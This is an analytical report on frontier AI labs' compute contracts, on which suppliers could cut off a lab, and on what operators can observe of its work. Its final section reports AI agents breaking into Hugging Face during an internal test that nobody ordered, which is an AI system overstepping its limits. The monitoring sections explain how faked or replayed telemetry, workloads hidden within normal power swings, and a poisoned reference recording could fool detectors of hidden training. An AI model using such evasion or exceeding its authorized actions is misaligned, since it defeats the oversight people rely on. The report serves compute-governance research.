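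Anthropic accepts all this partly because the computing should be much cheaper. The Financial Times estimates that the Broadcom leases will cost about $7 billion a year per gigawatt once all the chips are in use. On the original terms of the SpaceX agreement, a gigawatt would cost about $30 billion a year, according to the investment bank Evercore ISI. The SpaceX price includes the building and electricity, while the Broadcom rent covers only equipment. The Kentucky lease averages $950 million a year for 401 MW, or roughly $2.4 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the cost of equipment and building to about $9.5 billion. Interest, electricity and staff would add to that, but the SpaceX price is still much higher.

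Google does not operate the leased data centers, but it designs their chips, guarantees Fluidstack's rent, invests in Anthropic and sells a competing model. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of Google, Amazon and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to Reuters. Fluidstack would be the first to notice a software failure or suspicious job on a cluster at Lake Mariner, whereas Google would be the first to notice one in its own cloud.

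### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table lists the computing contracts that Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus, as Tom's Hardware tabulated them. Nscale is a neocloud, like Lambda.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Dates | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, as leased equipment | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases starting from 2026 | Rent, without interest |
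| Google | Google TPUs | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Estimate |
| Amazon | Cloud services, including Trainium chips | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips in Azure | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Minimum |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Maximum |
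| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Maximum |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Approximate total |
| AMD | AMD Instinct MI450 chips | Over $20 billion | From 2027 | Expected value, with no fixed commitment |

Tom's Hardware adds these up to between $782 billion and $807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that this total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic must pay. Reuters had calculated $518 billion in September from a confidential draft. That figure covers six suppliers and includes the SpaceX maximum at the time.

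Three items explain the whole increase from $518 billion to $807 billion. The Google, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts grew by about $53 billion between the two versions. The Nscale and Lambda contracts, which were not in Reuters' sum, add another $86 billion, and the reserved TPU capacity accounts for up to $150 billion.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October. Observer reports that it later filled in $895.4 billion, then raised this to $900.9 billion in an amendment of November 10, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. Some payments run until 2045, much later than any end date in the table. These later payments are probably for buildings and power, since the Kentucky lease could run until about 2048 and Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years. The gap of roughly $100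 billion between the two totals isn't necessarily the price of the buildings, because Anthropic may count the SpaceX and AMD contracts differently from journalists.

### Figures that cannot be added

Many of the headline sums count the same money at different stages. Lenders promised the two vehicles $34.5 billion and $63 billion to pay for equipment, and Anthropic's rent to Broadcom repays them. Adding either sum to the $161.2 billion would count the same chips twice. The Broadcom notes are a loan to pay that rent, so only the interest on them is extra.

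UA.News also reports $125.2 billion in payments under five-year leases for Anthropic Direct. This is almost certainly part of the $161.2 billion, because the $36 billion difference equals five years of rent on the first batch of TPUs at $7.2 billion a year. The $125.2 billion would then be the rent on the later 3.5 GW.

Building contracts cause a similar problem. Hut 8's $7 billion at River Bend is what Fluidstack will pay Hut 8, and what Anthropic will pay Fluidstack is not public. More companies are involved at Beacon Point, Hut 8's campus in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8 reportedly leases the campus to Nvidia, and Lambda will install Nvidia chips there and sell the computing to Anthropic for $35 billion over six years. Hut 8's two leases on the campus are worth $19.6 billion over 15 years. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8* warns against adding the two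 amounts. Anthropic's contract may cover only half of the campus. The $35 billion is already in the table, where it makes up most of Lambda's $41.3 billion. Anthropic will be Lambda's cloud customer at Beacon Point, so the site is not Anthropic's own, and neither are Amazon's sites.

Adding up gigawatts also risks counting the same capacity twice. Broadcom described its 3.5 GW as additional to 1 GW that Anthropic was getting in 2026 under a Google Cloud agreement. The first financing vehicle bought about 1 GW of TPUs, which may be the same gigawatt as the one in the Google Cloud agreement or a different one. The companies haven't said which, and Anthropic's reference in May to 5 GW from Google and Broadcom together doesn't settle it.

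### How much is still hyperscaler capacity?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold contracts worth at least $269.4 billion, about 30 percent of the $900.9 billion total and close to the 31 percent that Mint reported. If Google supplied all of the reserved TPU capacity, and the total includes that capacity, the three companies' share would rise to between 44 and 47 percent. These percentages exclude the Broadcom rent, even though Google designed every chip it covers.

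Current spending is split differently. Anthropic's computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and SpaceX earned about $5 billion that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX received about half of the bill and the hyperscalers at most the other half. Newmoney reports that about half of the bill went on rented cloud capacity, including SpaceX's, which suggests that Anthropic puts some of its hyperscaler contracts in a different accounting category. Anthropic's own sites can't account for the other half, because 42 MW of TPUs would cost only about $75 million a quarter at the Broadcom rate.

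The hyperscalers' share of the computing capacity was probably higher than their share of the spending, since SpaceX charges much more per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1,037 MW of IT power, all for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The chips that Anthropic rented at Colossus on the June terms drew roughly 540 MW, and Lake Mariner had 42 MW. On these figures, Amazon supplied about 64 percent of the capacity at known sites and Lake Mariner less than 3 percent. Including Google's data centers and Amazon's other sites would raise the hyperscalers' share, while including the October enlargement of the SpaceX contract would lower it.

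The five Fluidstack sites and Kentucky would have about 1,830 MW in total if they all opened as planned. Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW at New Carlisle alone by early 2028. Anthropic has leased about 4.5 GW of chips, far more than the six sites could hold, so it must be planning to use other buildings, perhaps through Theseus. For now, Amazon also hosts much of Anthropic's most sensitive work. In its May 2026 funding announcement, which GIC also published, Anthropic described Amazon's cloud as "our primary cloud provider and training partner".

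## Who could still cut off or slow down a lab's computing?

Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI can physically switch off machines that OpenAI or Anthropic uses, because their own staff run them. Whether they may do so depends on their contracts, most of which are secret. The public terms let suppliers act over unpaid bills, insolvency or a court order, but none of those terms is confirmed to cover misuse of a model.

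### Cloud providers

The fullest public example is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. It covers bare-metal access, so OpenAI runs its own software on CoreWeave's servers. The published copy has many gaps, including most of the notice periods. Apart from requests by OpenAI itself, CoreWeave may suspend the service only in these cases:

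- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand
- the two companies have agreed on a planned outage
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as an electrical failure, interrupts the service
- OpenAI has still not paid an undisputed bill some time after receiving notice

If CoreWeave receives an official order, it must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it. If the order comes from a court or the police, CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge it if OpenAI asks. Insiders who controlled OpenAI's management would therefore probably hear of the order from CoreWeave before the machines stopped.

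OpenAI must follow CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, but the policy's text is missing from the published copy of the contract. If OpenAI or its staff break the policy or use the service unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is to make OpenAI cover the resulting legal claims, and CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate." OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to suspend any user who breaks the contract. That could work against a rogue employee, but not if the people who would have to suspend the user are involved.

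CoreWeave can end the contract if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to correct some other serious breach. Even then, it must normally keep the service running for a transition period and give at least two weeks' written notice before switching it off. After that it may sell the servers or set them up for another customer.

Cloud providers routinely cut off ordinary accounts, so OpenAI negotiated unusually strong protection in its contract with CoreWeave. Other suppliers may have kept more power to cut off a lab. No contract this complete between a frontier lab and Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft ever had the right to stop OpenAI over misuse. OpenAI and CoreWeave agreed to keep even the existence of their contract confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it with the US securities regulator.

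### Anthropic's contracts

More is known about how Anthropic's contracts can end because its prospectus describes them. The table lists the exit terms as Tom's Hardware summarizes them. A "material breach" is a violation serious enough for the other side to end the contract, usually after the offender has had time to correct it.

| Supplier | How Anthropic can leave | Known exit for the supplier |
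|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's uncorrected material breach | None reported, except perhaps after a serious breach |
| Google | Google's uncorrected material breach | None reported, except perhaps after a serious breach |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's uncorrected material breach, or capacity not delivered | None reported, except perhaps after a serious breach |
| Broadcom | Only on default | Anthropic's default |
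| Nscale | Missed delivery or availability targets, or uncorrected material breach | None reported |
| Lambda | Missed delivery milestones, or uncorrected material breach | Lambda can end $34.9 billion of the deal if it doesn't secure the building lease in time, as can Anthropic |
| AMD | AMD's uncorrected material breach | None reported |
| SpaceXAI | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 | The same |

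Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable unless there is a serious, uncorrected breach, according to a trade report cited in Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If that binds both sides, Amazon could not drop Anthropic over a concern alone, but would have to identify a breach and probably allow time to correct it. There is no public information on whether misuse of a model would count as such a breach.

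These suppliers also have a financial reason to continue. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use its models. A supplier that ended its contract early could lose that guaranteed income.

SpaceX is the exception, and it apparently received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. After the initial periods of their contracts end, either company can leave without a reason by giving 90 days' notice. Infobae calculates that if one of them gave notice as soon as it could, the contracts would end around late April and late June 2027. Anthropic would have little time to replace that much capacity, but the cutoff would still come far too late to stop insiders who were already misusing a model.

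### Musk's version of the SpaceX deal

Musk has described Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX differently from SpaceX's prospectus. Under the prospectus terms quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay through May 2029 unless either side left on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) accordingly reported a three-year agreement. About a week later, Musk described a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

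The passage from SpaceX's prospectus has no 180-day minimum, but Anthropic's later prospectus partly supports Musk, since it describes initial periods during which neither side can cancel. A 180-day term that began around the start of July 2026, when the first capacity had arrived, would end close to January 2027. The March date may belong to a later agreement. Musk's reason for the short term was commercial, since SpaceX might want the chips back if computing became "super tight" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*).

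Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether it was in the contract. Willison presumes that Musk would decide for himself what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Willison's concern is reasonable, since Musk would be judging a direct competitor.

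If the condition is in the contract, it is the only known term that lets a supplier cut off a frontier lab because of how its model behaves. If it isn't, SpaceX has no known right to take the chips back over misuse before 2027. From then on it could end the deal by giving notice, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so over safety concerns or because it wanted the capacity for Grok.

According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X on November 11, 2026, the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, Infobae reports. Neither company was reported to have given notice by November 17.

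### Lenders and guarantors

A lender has little control over a site while the borrower keeps paying, and the borrower is often not the lab. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha lists a March 2025 contract with OpenAI among its defined terms. If CoreWeave stopped repaying a loan secured on its servers, its lenders could claim machines that OpenAI was using, even if OpenAI had paid every bill. In the contract signed in May, CoreWeave promised that no lien (a creditor's claim on property) would restrict OpenAI's use of the service. OpenAI could hold CoreWeave to that promise, but the promise would not necessarily bind the lenders.

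SB Energy will lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, to an OpenAI affiliate, and Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value for the leases on the first 4.25 GW of IT power. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. The original figure, reported in July 2026, was $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. The article compares the arrangement to a car lease in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a set amount if the driver gives it up.

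Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI became insolvent and defaulted on a lease, or otherwise failed to make the required payments. Nvidia could then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). If the building brought in less than the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would pay SB Energy the difference. OpenAI would owe Nvidia the same amount, but might never repay it if insolvent.

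Some reports, including Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), say Nvidia's guarantee covers part of OpenAI's rent and power payments, while The Next Web says it backs the buildings and not the rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* helps reconcile these accounts by explaining that the guaranteed minimum consists of data center, power and transmission costs. Those costs help determine how much Nvidia might owe, but Nvidia does not pay OpenAI's monthly bills.

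The guarantee gives Nvidia no power over what OpenAI does with its models. Nvidia's rights over the leases depend on missed payments or insolvency. They generally won't take effect until the leases start, with the first capacity due in 2028, and could end early if OpenAI obtained a satisfactory credit rating.

SB Energy will probably have lenders of its own. It has not settled the financing, but Cyprus Mail reports that people familiar with the talks told Reuters it would include debt, probably project loans and perhaps bonds. Lenders would normally want a claim on the site, so if SB Energy defaulted, OpenAI could have to deal with a new landlord through no fault of its own.

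### Chip makers and power suppliers

Chip makers have the most influence before they deliver. Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment at Pike County, so a delay or a decision to serve other customers first could hold up the campus. It can also choose whether to support the remaining 3.75 GW, which Nvidia (2026) describes as an option. After delivery, chip makers' influence is limited to repairs, software updates and future orders. Public accounts of the labs' deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom mention no right to disable delivered chips. Holding back future chips could slow the training of a larger model but would not stop insiders from running an existing one.

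Power suppliers can act much faster. CBS News reports that Georgia Power may temporarily cut deliveries to OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, by up to 1 GW to keep the grid reliable. That is about 31 percent of the 3.2 GW planned for the site. The remaining 2.2 GW would support roughly 1.6 to 1.8 GW of IT power, about twice the capacity at Abilene.

Georgia Power agreed to this so that it could manage peaks in demand and perhaps build fewer power plants. When the utility may act doesn't depend on what OpenAI runs on the machines. Georgia Power would normally not know if someone was misusing a model. In a cut, OpenAI would probably decide which jobs to pause, so insiders could keep their own job running and pause someone else's.

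A utility could also disconnect a data center, but US utilities generally have to serve customers who pay and follow the published rules. They can cut off a customer for unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. A utility would probably need a government order to disconnect a lab over its use of AI. Disconnection would also have less effect on a data center with on-site generation.

### A landlord and a chip owner try to stop a lab

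Anthropic's commitments for chips are separate from those for data centers, IBTimes UK notes, so an attempt to stop the lab could involve several companies. At Lake Mariner, the landlord is Akela, a TeraWulf subsidiary. A financing vehicle owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Fluidstack apparently operates them. Akela and the chip owner might both want to stop the lab if, for example, they became convinced that people at Anthropic were using an unreleased model for a crime.

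Akela would have no obvious claim against Anthropic, because its tenant is Fluidstack, and it could end the lease only if Fluidstack had broken it. Commercial leases often require tenants to obey the law. If this one does, Akela might argue that Fluidstack broke it by allowing a crime on the premises. Akela would first have to give Google, as guarantor, the chance to correct the default. If neither Google nor Fluidstack fixed it, Akela could try to end the lease, and might need a court to evict Fluidstack. Akela's lenders rely on Fluidstack's rent, so they would have reason to object.

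The chip owner leases the chips to Anthropic, and the published ground for taking them back is default. If Anthropic kept paying its rent, the chip owner would have to show that misuse broke some other term of the lease, and the public summaries mention no such term. A default would also involve Broadcom, which backs the lease. The chip owner would need Fluidstack to shut the machines down, and to remove them it would need access to a building that it neither owns nor rents.

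Fluidstack could stop the machines within minutes, but its agreement with Anthropic is secret, so outsiders can't know whether it allows this. If the terms are like CoreWeave's, Fluidstack would break the contract by acting without an official order, and would risk losing one of its most important customers. The quickest lawful step for all three companies would probably be to take their evidence to the police or a regulator. A court order could then require Fluidstack to act, whatever its contract allowed.

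### Who would know when to act?

Large cloud companies still hold much of the outside leverage over the labs. Amazon runs most of Anthropic's known capacity, and Oracle runs the machines on which OpenAI trains at Abilene. At the newer sites, the landlord, chip owner, operator and financiers share leverage over the lab.

Splitting control of a site among several companies could make a lab easier to stop, because the site needs a building, power, chips and an operator, and a company that provides any one of these could in principle halt it. In practice, each company has narrow grounds for acting. Labs also use several suppliers, so a lab that lost one site would still have others. Insiders who only wanted to run many copies of an existing model could move the work elsewhere.

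Lenders and guarantors watch for missed payments and falling asset values, and utilities watch demand on the grid. None of them would have a reason to act if insiders misused the computing of a lab that paid its bills. Operators are better placed to notice something odd, but CoreWeave, the operator whose contract is public, could not suspend service just because it noticed misuse. A government could order a supplier to stop, but somebody would first have to tell it what was happening.

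SpaceXAI is the hardest lab for outsiders to stop, because no outside cloud company runs the machines it uses for Grok. The Tennessee Valley Authority could cut grid power to Colossus 2, but the turbines in Southaven could keep much of the site running.

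## What can a site's owner or operator see of the work done inside?

A supplier can act on misuse only if it knows about it, and what it can find out depends mostly on its role at the site. A company whose staff run the machines can usually tell how many chips are busy and when, but not which model is running or which employee started the job. A landlord has readings of electricity use and heat, and a company that only finances the chips may have little more than payment records.

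### What each signal reveals

| Signal | Who normally has it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing | Cloud company or landlord | Customer, hardware, hours | The jobs and the people behind them |
| Power draw | Landlord, utility, operator | Total activity; with a fast meter, the rhythm of a large training run | Model and purpose |
| Cooling | Whoever runs the facility | Total activity, with a delay | Nearly everything else |
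| Network traffic | Whoever runs the switches | Volume, timing and destinations | Content, if the lab encrypts it |
| Chip telemetry (built-in readings of load, memory, power and temperature) | Whoever controls the machine's operating system | How hard each chip is working, and in what pattern | Code and data |
| Cluster software | Whoever schedules the jobs | Who started each job, when, and on how many chips | The true purpose, if someone mislabels a job |
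| Stored data | Whoever runs the storage | Volume and timing; contents if unencrypted | Contents, if the lab holds the keys |

Cloud companies also use their billing and service records to spot fraud and abuse and to answer enforceable government requests, according to Heim and colleagues, who drew partly on the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda. Billing records reveal less about the work at a self-directed site, because the lab's bill under a take-or-pay contract barely depends on what its chips do.

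Power readings can be more useful. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second. They draw less power during the exchange, so the whole building's demand rises and falls. During inference, requests start and finish at different times, so the swings blur together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that data center and grid operators already treat the swings from training as an engineering problem. The companies that manage the power at Abilene or Lake Mariner may therefore know when a large run is under way just from keeping the supply steady.

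An operator can learn little more from cooling data than from power data. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling load follows the power load, but water and metal warm up too slowly to show a pattern that repeats every second.

Network traffic is harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that traffic between chips in the same server would distinguish training from inference, since both spread their work across neighboring chips. Job size is another clue, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days, but they rate it as weak where there is effectively one customer, who can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent. They were writing about countries checking on each other, but a data center with a single tenant has the same problem.

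Cluster software assigns jobs to machines, and its records are the most useful for catching an insider because they can connect a job to a person. Where the lab runs its own cluster software, those records belong to the lab.

### What bare metal and encryption take away

In an ordinary cloud service, the provider runs software called a hypervisor underneath the customer's operating system. The hypervisor divides a machine among customers and lets the provider record how much each one is doing. The provider could in principle also use it to read a customer's memory, although its security rules would normally forbid this. Bare-metal access removes the hypervisor and gives the customer control of everything from the operating system up.

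The provider can then no longer read the chip telemetry directly. Software on the machine reads these values, so if the lab controls the software, the provider gets only what the lab passes on. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that whoever controls the software could report values without measuring them, or replay readings from an authorized job while another runs. A bare-metal provider still has the power feeds, the network switches and usually a small management controller in each server, which reports on the hardware without going through the operating system.

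Encryption can protect data on disk, on the network and in use. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator with full access to the machine can't read the model or the users' questions. The administrator can still see how many chips are working, for how long and at what power.

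Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could also use the hardware that encrypts data in use to prove certain facts about a job to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest. The lab would have to cooperate, and its management would decide which facts to prove.

It is unclear whether the machines at Abilene, Colossus or Lake Mariner use confidential computing. But CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI provides bare-metal access, so at least one supplier has agreed to stay out of a lab's software.

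### Five companies with different views

The table compares what each company could see, what the public terms say about looking, and what anyone is known to do.

| Company | Technically possible | Public contract terms | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler running its own cloud | All physical signals, billing and network; chip telemetry unless the lab has bare-metal access | None complete for a frontier lab | Keeps usage records; power profiling of AI work on Microsoft's Azure |
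| Oracle at Abilene | Nearly the same, except that Crusoe runs the buildings | None on monitoring | None reported |
| Landlord, such as Crusoe or TeraWulf | Power and cooling by building; people and equipment entering | Terms on rent, default and infrastructure; none known on workloads | None reported beyond running the site |
| Financing vehicle that owns the TPUs at Lake Mariner | Payments, and any reports on the chips that its contracts require | Rights after a default | Collects rent |
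| SpaceXAI as Anthropic's landlord | Everything a hyperscaler has, plus its own power plant | Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data | None reported |

A hyperscaler can see the most because it holds the building, the machines and the customer's account. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites research, done for energy planning, that profiled the power use of language models across an Azure fleet and found systematic differences between training and inference. No hyperscaler is publicly known to have used such data to check what a frontier lab was doing.

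Oracle should have most of the same records at Abilene, since OpenAI's work there runs on Oracle's cloud. It isn't public whether OpenAI rents bare metal. If it does, Oracle would have little direct access to the telemetry or the list of jobs. Oracle could still notice that thousands of machines had started working in step, but it would have no obvious reason to ask why, because OpenAI rents the machines to train models.

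Crusoe could measure the load of each of the eight buildings separately, so it might notice a large training run starting or a building going idle, but it doesn't need an account on the cluster to do its job. TeraWulf will be in a similar position at Hawesville, where it has to operate the electrical and cooling systems. Both could also notice unfamiliar staff or equipment arriving, but that wouldn't reveal an insider who logs in remotely.

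The financing vehicle that owns the TPUs at Lake Mariner can see the least of the work done inside. Its lenders need to know that the chips exist, work and can be resold if Anthropic stops paying, so their contracts probably require reports on the chips' location and condition.

SpaceXAI has the fullest set of physical signals of the five, and its staff run the machines. But Anthropic has good reason to shut a competitor out of its software. Musk has claimed that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, yet power and temperature readings would not show SpaceXAI how Claude was behaving. To learn that, it would have to rely on public reports, on Anthropic or on data that Anthropic presumably protects.

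### A worked example: Colossus 1

Some parties know only how many chips a site has and how much power it uses. Colossus 1 shows how far that gets them. Epoch AI puts it at about 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, which is roughly half the 8-bit rate behind Epoch AI's conversion. Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they wait for data and for each other. If they averaged 35 percent of it, an assumption for the sake of the example, then:

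operations per second = 276,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁹

time for 10²⁶ operations = 10²⁶ ÷ (9.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.04 million seconds ≈ 12 days

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

| Share of Colossus 1 | H100-equivalents | IT power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 276,000 | 340 MW | 12 days |
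| Half | 138,000 | 170 MW | 24 days |
| A tenth | 27,600 | 34 MW | 120 days |

An observer who knew the number of chips could calculate the most computation the site could do in 12 days, about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. A power meter would show whether the chips had been busy. Drawing 340 MW for 12 days uses about 98 gigawatt-hours, but the same electricity could have gone into one training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten runs of a tenth that size, or millions of customers' questions. Kimpson and colleagues caution that total energy gives only a loose limit on the amount of computation when the operator wants to mislead the observer.

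Neither measurement identifies the model or the person using it. SpaceXAI knows that Anthropic is the customer at Colossus 1, but it can't tell from that which team at Anthropic started a job or whether Anthropic's management knew about it.

Insiders could hide a substantial project inside these totals. A project using a tenth of the site would draw about 34 MW. Average consumption usually falls between 60 and 80 percent of capacity, a range of 68 MW at this site, so an extra 34 MW could easily stay within it. If the project displaced other work instead of using idle chips, total power might barely change.

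### The plan to make cloud companies record-keepers

Heim and colleagues modeled their 2024 proposal on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and look into suspicious payments. In 2023, Egan and Heim had worked out such a "know your customer" scheme for large buyers of computing, and in early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on cloud companies' foreign customers.

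Besides keeping records, checking labs' reports and refusing service to rule-breakers, the provider would help protect a lab's models from theft. For a large training run, the steps might be:

1. The lab notifies the government before starting the run.
2. It tells the cloud company how much computing it will use and for what.
3. The cloud company compares this with its own records of the machines.
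4. If the two don't match, it asks the lab for an explanation, as a bank might ask about an unusual transfer, and can refer the case to the regulator.

Heim and colleagues expected this to be efficient because one provider usually serves several AI companies, so a regulator would deal with fewer companies. They also proposed spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

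The plan would work better at some of the new sites than at others. Oracle could do at Abilene what Microsoft could have done in Azure. TeraWulf could report power use but has no records of individual jobs. SpaceXAI could keep records on Anthropic, but it would be checking itself when it uses Colossus for Grok.

The proposal also depended on providers being able to recognize the kind of work a customer was doing, which researchers have since tested experimentally.

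### Can outside signals tell training from inference?

Four studies published in 2026 suggest that measurements of a chip or facility can reveal what work is being done, at least for training that nobody is trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari used built-in telemetry, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in a chip's supply cable, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole facility. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used a current probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared.

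| Study | Measurement | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million samples a second | One H200 chip; 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, at 1% false alarms |
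| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 chip; 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of hidden-training windows flagged; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

Rahman and Tajdari's method would be the cheapest to deploy because the readings already exist. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on about 117 chip-hours of recordings. The program's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. Even the ordinary false-positive rate of 3 percent would wrongly flag about 300 jobs at a site with 10,000 separate inference jobs.

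They distinguish between using the method against a cloud tenant and against a hardware operator. A tenant controls its own programs but not the host machine's operating system, so the provider can trust the readings. An operator controls all the software, so the method works only if the chips themselves prevent tampering. A lab with bare-metal access is formally a tenant, but it controls the operating system, so its provider is in much the same position as a regulator monitoring an owner.

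A probe on the cable avoids this problem because the lab's software can't alter what it measures. Gargiulo and Kulp tested 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and evaluated their classifier on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. Attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate in some cases and slowed the training. The drawback is that someone would have to install probes inside the data center and protect them from tampering.

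A facility meter would need much less access, but the signal is harder to extract. The rhythm of a training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. They then search for the best path through the frames, using the score

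V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency band the path occupies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that band's power relative to the typical level in the frame. The second sum is a penalty for jumping between bands. A real training run produces a bright line that moves slowly and scores high. Inference mostly produces scattered noise, which scores low. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1 percent of simulated traces without a dominant training run exceeded it.

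The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a utility's billing meter, which typically records use over many minutes, is far too slow. Checking every five minutes with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would also produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined a full day of readings in one test, which raised a false alarm in only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

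The facility results are the least certain of the four because they come from a model of a data center, and the researchers have not checked their model of inference against real measurements. Other work with a regular cycle, including some inference, can also set off the alarm. Batteries between the chips and the meter can smooth out the cycle, and operators may install them for the grid's benefit. At Colossus, a meter on the grid side of the Tesla batteries might miss a run that a meter closer to the chips would pick up.

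Kimpson's later study uses a detector that needs no examples of training. The verifier records a chip doing each kind of declared work, in this case generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. A model learns what those recordings look like and flags anything that departs from them. In a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm while the chip was idle. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if it were typical, 200,000 monitored chips would produce over half a million a day. A verifier would then have to watch only a sample of chips or respond only when several raised the alarm together.

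The main weakness is the reference recording. If it leaves out a kind of permitted work, the system usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier realizes something is wrong. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the system can learn to accept training and may then miss it later without any warning.

All four studies look for hidden training, so even a perfect detector of it would miss insiders who only ran an existing model. Kimpson's method might flag a model that behaved very differently from the declared ones, but a private copy of a model the lab already runs would probably match the reference.

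### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so it was not insider misuse, but a lab's computers were still used in a way they should not have been, so it is useful to know who noticed. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

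| Date | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring systems | OpenAI took an internal software service offline; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Staff began stopping the tests |
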